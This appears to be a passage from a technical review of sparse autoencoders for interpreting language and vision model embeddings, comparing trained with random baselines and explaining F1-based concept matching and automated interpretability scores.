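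In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues ran a version of the first test on the language models Gemma and Llama. They kept part of each autoencoder random, or close to random, and trained the rest. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge. They reconstructed the embeddings somewhat less well, scoring 0.79 against 0.85.

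One of the three baselines lets each dictionary vector move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point (a cosine similarity of 0.8), which leaves considerable room for learning. The other two freeze either the dictionary vectors or the weights that determine when units activate.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known vectors. When some vectors were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the vectors. An accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the parts that make up the embeddings.

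Mahner and colleagues came close to running the second test in vision when they applied their method to untrained encoders. The method is not a sparse autoencoder, but it also learns a decomposition from the embeddings, and it found dimensions that recurred across the untrained architectures. Participants labelled only dimensions from the 162 reference models, so it is unknown how many of the untrained networks' dimensions people would find meaningful.

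### Matching dictionary units to human concepts

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared trained autoencoders with untrained ones on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings. They treated each unit as on or off for each image and checked how well this matched human annotations, such as whether a bird has a striped belly.

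The match is measured by the F₁ score, which penalises both missed images and false alarms:

F₁ = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of images with the concept for which the unit is on, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of missed images. Suppose 100 images show a striped belly. One unit is on for 50 of them, another is on for 40 of the other 50, and neither gives a false alarm. The first unit alone scores 0.67, but the two together score 0.95. Klotz and colleagues therefore also matched each concept to a small group of units, adding units one at a time as long as the score improved. Groups consistently matched the annotations better than single units did.

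A large dictionary has more candidate units, so some will match a concept by chance. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder.

A unit can also match a concept because it responds to something that often appears with that concept, such as the habitat of striped birds. The researchers therefore made pairs of synthetic images that differ in one property, such as a plain or striped belly. Units matched to "striped" should switch on when the plain image is replaced by the striped one, and units matched to "plain" should switch off.

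Of the measures Klotz and colleagues evaluated, only the matching score and this second test reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Dictionaries trained on CLIP and DINOv2 therefore correspond to human concepts better than random ones do. Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to respond less reliably when only the property changed. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

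Both conditions used pretrained encoders, so the comparison measures the benefit of training the dictionary. Repeating the tests on autoencoders trained on an untrained CLIP would show how much pretraining the encoder helps.

Any such comparison depends on the measure used. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) studied autoencoders trained on patch embeddings from DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. A language model proposed a concept for a unit based on captions of image patches and the unit's responses to them, then used that concept to predict the unit's responses to other patches. The correlation between predicted and actual responses gave an interpretability score, which the researchers checked in a user study. Common measures, such as reconstruction accuracy and how close the dictionary vectors are to perpendicular, did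 not correlate with this score or with one another.

A dictionary can therefore do well on the usual measures even when people can't easily understand its units. Automated interpretability scores need a random baseline too, because the partly random autoencoders in the language experiments scored almost as high as the trained ones on a similar measure.
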